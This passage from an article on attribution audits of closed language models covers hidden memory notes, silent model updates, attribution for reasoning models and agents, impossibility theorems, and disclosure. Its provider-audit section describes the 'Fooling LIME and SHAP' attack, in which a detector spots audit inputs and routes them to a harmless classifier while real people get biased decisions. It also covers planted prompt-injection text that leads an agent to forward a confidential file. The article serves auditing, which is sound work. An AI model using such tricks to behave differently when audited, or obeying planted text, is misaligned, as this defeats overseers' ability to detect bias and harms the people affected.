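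The legal prompt shows why the total can't be divided from outside. Suppose the user sends it to a chatbot whose memory holds a note from an earlier conversation saying that Omar Haddad wants the matter closed quickly. The chatbot retrieves the note only when the prompt includes his name.

| Name in the prompt | Recommends the caution, with the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Omar Haddad | 70% | 55% |
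| Peter Collins | 62% | 50% |

The user observes only the 70% and the 50%. Most of the 20-point gap comes from the note, but without the other two figures, the user can't rule out that it comes from the model's reaction to the name instead. Even with all four figures, there is more than one way to divide the gap, because the note and the name interact. The name accounts for 8 points if the note is always present and 5 if it is always absent.

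A developer who runs the retrieval step can fill in the whole table by sending the same note with both names. Someone using a finished product usually can't, although turning memory off and using a new account may help.

A hidden system prompt may affect the scores of other parts of the prompt, but it never gets a score itself because it is the same in every altered prompt. For example, if the operator has instructed the model to recommend the quickest resolution for clients on a certain list, a listed client's name will score high. The user cannot tell whether the company that trained the model or the company that deployed it is responsible.

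Agents also act on the world, so repeating a run may send real emails or place real orders. The user has to replace the tools with simulated ones, and the scores then describe how the agent behaves with simulated tools.

### Silent updates

Providers often sell access to fixed versions of a model, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they may still change their software or hardware, or modify the model to block newly discovered misuse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists fine-tuning, lower numerical precision and a new system prompt as possible changes.

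A model update in the middle of an attribution can ruin the scores. If the user collects all the responses to the original prompt on Monday and all the responses to the altered prompts on Tuesday, and an overnight update lowers an answer's share from 90% to 75%, even parts of the prompt that have no effect will seem to have one of 15 points. Sending the original and altered prompts in random order prevents this error.

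Users can also test for model changes directly. *Log Probability Tracking* finds that log probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. When an API returns only text, *You've Changed* (2025) finds that a standard statistical test can detect whether text samples from different dates came from the same model. It would be sensible to send the same check prompts before and after every attribution, and again before relying on old scores.

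### Attribution for reasoning models and agents

Researchers have begun to attribute the individual steps of a model's reasoning, but their methods need more access than closed APIs give. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called AttriCoT. It divides the prompt and the model's written reasoning into units, removes each unit in turn, and measures how the log probability of every later unit changes. A linear fit then gives a score for each pair of earlier and later units. With ten prompt sentences and 50 units of output, 61 passes through the model (one with nothing removed) produce 1,725 scores.

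The researchers tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets by removing the highest-ranked units and measuring the fall in log probability. On school mathematics problems with DS-Llama-8B, the area under the resulting curve was 231, compared with 196 for the closest earlier method. When the model ranked the units itself, the best result was 107. The test favours AttriCoT because it computes its scores from the same drops in log probability. Still, the gap between measuring effects and asking the model is large, and AttriCoT beat the model's own rankings on all five datasets.

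AttriCoT's scores also suggest that a prompt's influence changes during the reasoning. The first units depended heavily on the prompt, then the dependence fell, and it typically rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues interpret the later rise as the model checking its answer against the question, which they still plan to test.

Like ContextCite in the birth-year example, AttriCoT keeps the text already generated fixed when it removes a sentence from the prompt. Its scores therefore measure the sentence's direct effect given this reasoning, while text-only attribution also includes the sentence's effect on the reasoning.

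AttriCoT can't be used on most leading closed models because their reasoning is hidden, so the user has neither the text of the reasoning units nor their log probabilities. If the provider shows a summary of the reasoning, it is not a substitute, because the model didn't generate its answer from the summary.

For agents, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the record of a run to the model one component at a time. A component is a user message, a retrieved memory, a tool result or a step of the agent's own. Its score is the rise in the log probability of the final action when it appears:

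g(i) = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

The method then scores the sentences within the most important components. In one case, a financial assistant that was supposed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message from the user saying that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

This score is calculated by adding components in a single order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders, so if two components contain the same information, the first gets all the credit. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers constructed just eight runs around a memory or a tool result, all with Llama-3.1-70B. They suggest replacing log probability with the embedding similarity between the record and the action, which would work with text-only access. But that would measure whether the two are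 about the same subject, and a planted instruction might be about a different subject from the action it causes.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a popular class of methods can be no better than guessing for some common questions. The paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

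- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. Shapley values satisfy this, and the earlier list of axioms called it efficiency.
- Linear: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's gradients.

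The main theorem concerns small changes to one feature and makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

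Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. For any rule that decides between them from the scores alone,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case success rates for the two behaviours, each taken over all models that behave that way. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, for a sum of 1.

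A loan model whose only feature is income shows why. It gives an applicant earning $50,000 a 60% chance of approval and the baseline applicant, who earns $20,000, a 30% chance. Completeness therefore fixes the score for income at 0.3. The chance at $55,000 could still be 70% or 50%, because the score compares the applicant only with the baseline. The proof extends this to show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class has both.

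Because real models may not be worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could predict the effects of small changes. Both methods were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

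Direct tests escape the theorem because they observe the model at the inputs the question is about. To find out whether a small change in one feature matters, the user can try n random values within the range. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and a change of ε anywhere within a distance δ counts as important, the paper gives a test that never raises a false alarm and has

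sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five values give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features, according to the paper. When responses are generated randomly, false alarms are also possible, so the user needs to sample each value repeatedly.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to most prompt attributions, where a part is either present or absent. The proof assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. A name has thousands of possible values, so the warning does apply to names. Suppose deleting "Omar Haddad" lowers the share of responses that give a certain recommendation from 70% to 40%. In one model every name might give 70%, and in another only this name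 might. Deletion would produce the same score for both, but only the second model treats people differently by name. An auditor can test for that by swapping names, without using attribution.

### When the provider is the party being audited

All these tests assume that the model handles altered prompts in the same way as ordinary ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to exploit that assumption. They imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier and has to give regulators access to it. The company wraps it in a second program that recognizes altered inputs:

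output = biased classifier, if the input looks like real data; harmless classifier, otherwise

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes an attack that uses a detector to tell real records from the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The attack sends real records to a biased classifier and altered ones to a harmless classifier. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly describe the harmless classifier. The detector was trained on real records and altered copies. One of the paper's datasets covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, whom the biased classifier labeled high or low risk by race alone. The table shows how often the attack moved the top score from the sensitive feature to an irrelevant or harmless one.

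| Dataset (sensitive feature) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants (race) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime (race) | 100% | 100% |
| German credit (gender) | 91% | 85% |

The wrapped classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased ones on every real test case. Those built to fool SHAP matched on 75% to 91% of them, so hiding the bias from SHAP also made the classifier somewhat less biased in practice. The attack fails if the detector can't distinguish altered inputs from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes combining the two methods as a defence.

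Slack and colleagues built these classifiers themselves and did not accuse any company of using one. But a language model provider could easily recognize altered inputs, because an attribution typically sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts from one account, many with words missing. The provider could also serve a different model to a known auditor. Critics of unnatural prompts point out that the same distortion can arise without bad intent, for instance if a model asks for clarification whenever a prompt looks incomplete.

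When the provider has a stake in the result, the auditor should use altered prompts that could pass for ordinary ones, such as prompts with one name swapped for another rather than prompts with random words deleted. It also helps to use ordinary customer accounts, spread the requests over several days and mix them with unrelated ones. The strongest check is to compare the results with real cases from the deployed product, because the API may lack the product's system prompt, memory or tools even if the provider handles the auditor's requests like any others.

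### Uses with some evidence behind them

The best-supported use in auditing is tracing a response to planted text. In the prompt-injection experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite usually ranked the planted text first. With a closed model, an investigator who already suspects a sentence can test it by running the model with and without it. If an agent forwards a confidential file in 18 of 20 simulated runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence was almost certainly necessary for the action in that context. The test doesn't show who planted the sentence. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes using attribution during the run, by checking what caused each tool call.

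Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used scores to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether those sentences supported it. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model's confidence in "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it saw the whole context. In another experiment, the model answered again using only the highest-scoring sentences, and its answers improved on both datasets. Both experiments relied on log probabilities from an open model, so a text-only version would need to be tested separately.

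Discarding low-scoring text is riskier when people will use the remaining text to verify the answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a correct passage from software documentation that scores low because the model could supply the same information without it. Dropping the passage would remove the evidence a reader needs.

### What an auditor should disclose

Attribution scores are hard to evaluate, and often impossible to reproduce, without the details behind them. An auditor should publish at least the following with the scores:

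- The exact model name, the dates of the test, the temperature and reasoning settings, and which tools, memory and retrieval functions were active.
- The full prompt, how the auditor divided it, which parts stayed fixed and how the others changed.
- The response measure, the number of responses to each version and the margins of error.
- Every part and alteration tested, including those with no effect. An auditor who tries 50 names and reports only the largest difference will nearly always have something to report.
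- The results of the faithfulness tests, with those of random selection and word overlap for comparison.
- Any scores that came from a stand-in model or from the model's own account.
- How the auditor obtained access, who paid for it and whether the provider knew about the test.
- The raw responses, unless they contain private information.

For the legal prompt, an adequate summary might read: "From December 1 to 3, 2026, we sent one prompt 800 times to this model through its public API, in random order, with default settings and no tools or memory. It recommended accepting the caution in 70% of the 400 responses for Omar Haddad and 50% of the 400 for Peter Collins, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 27). We tested no other names or prompts. The provider did not know about the test."
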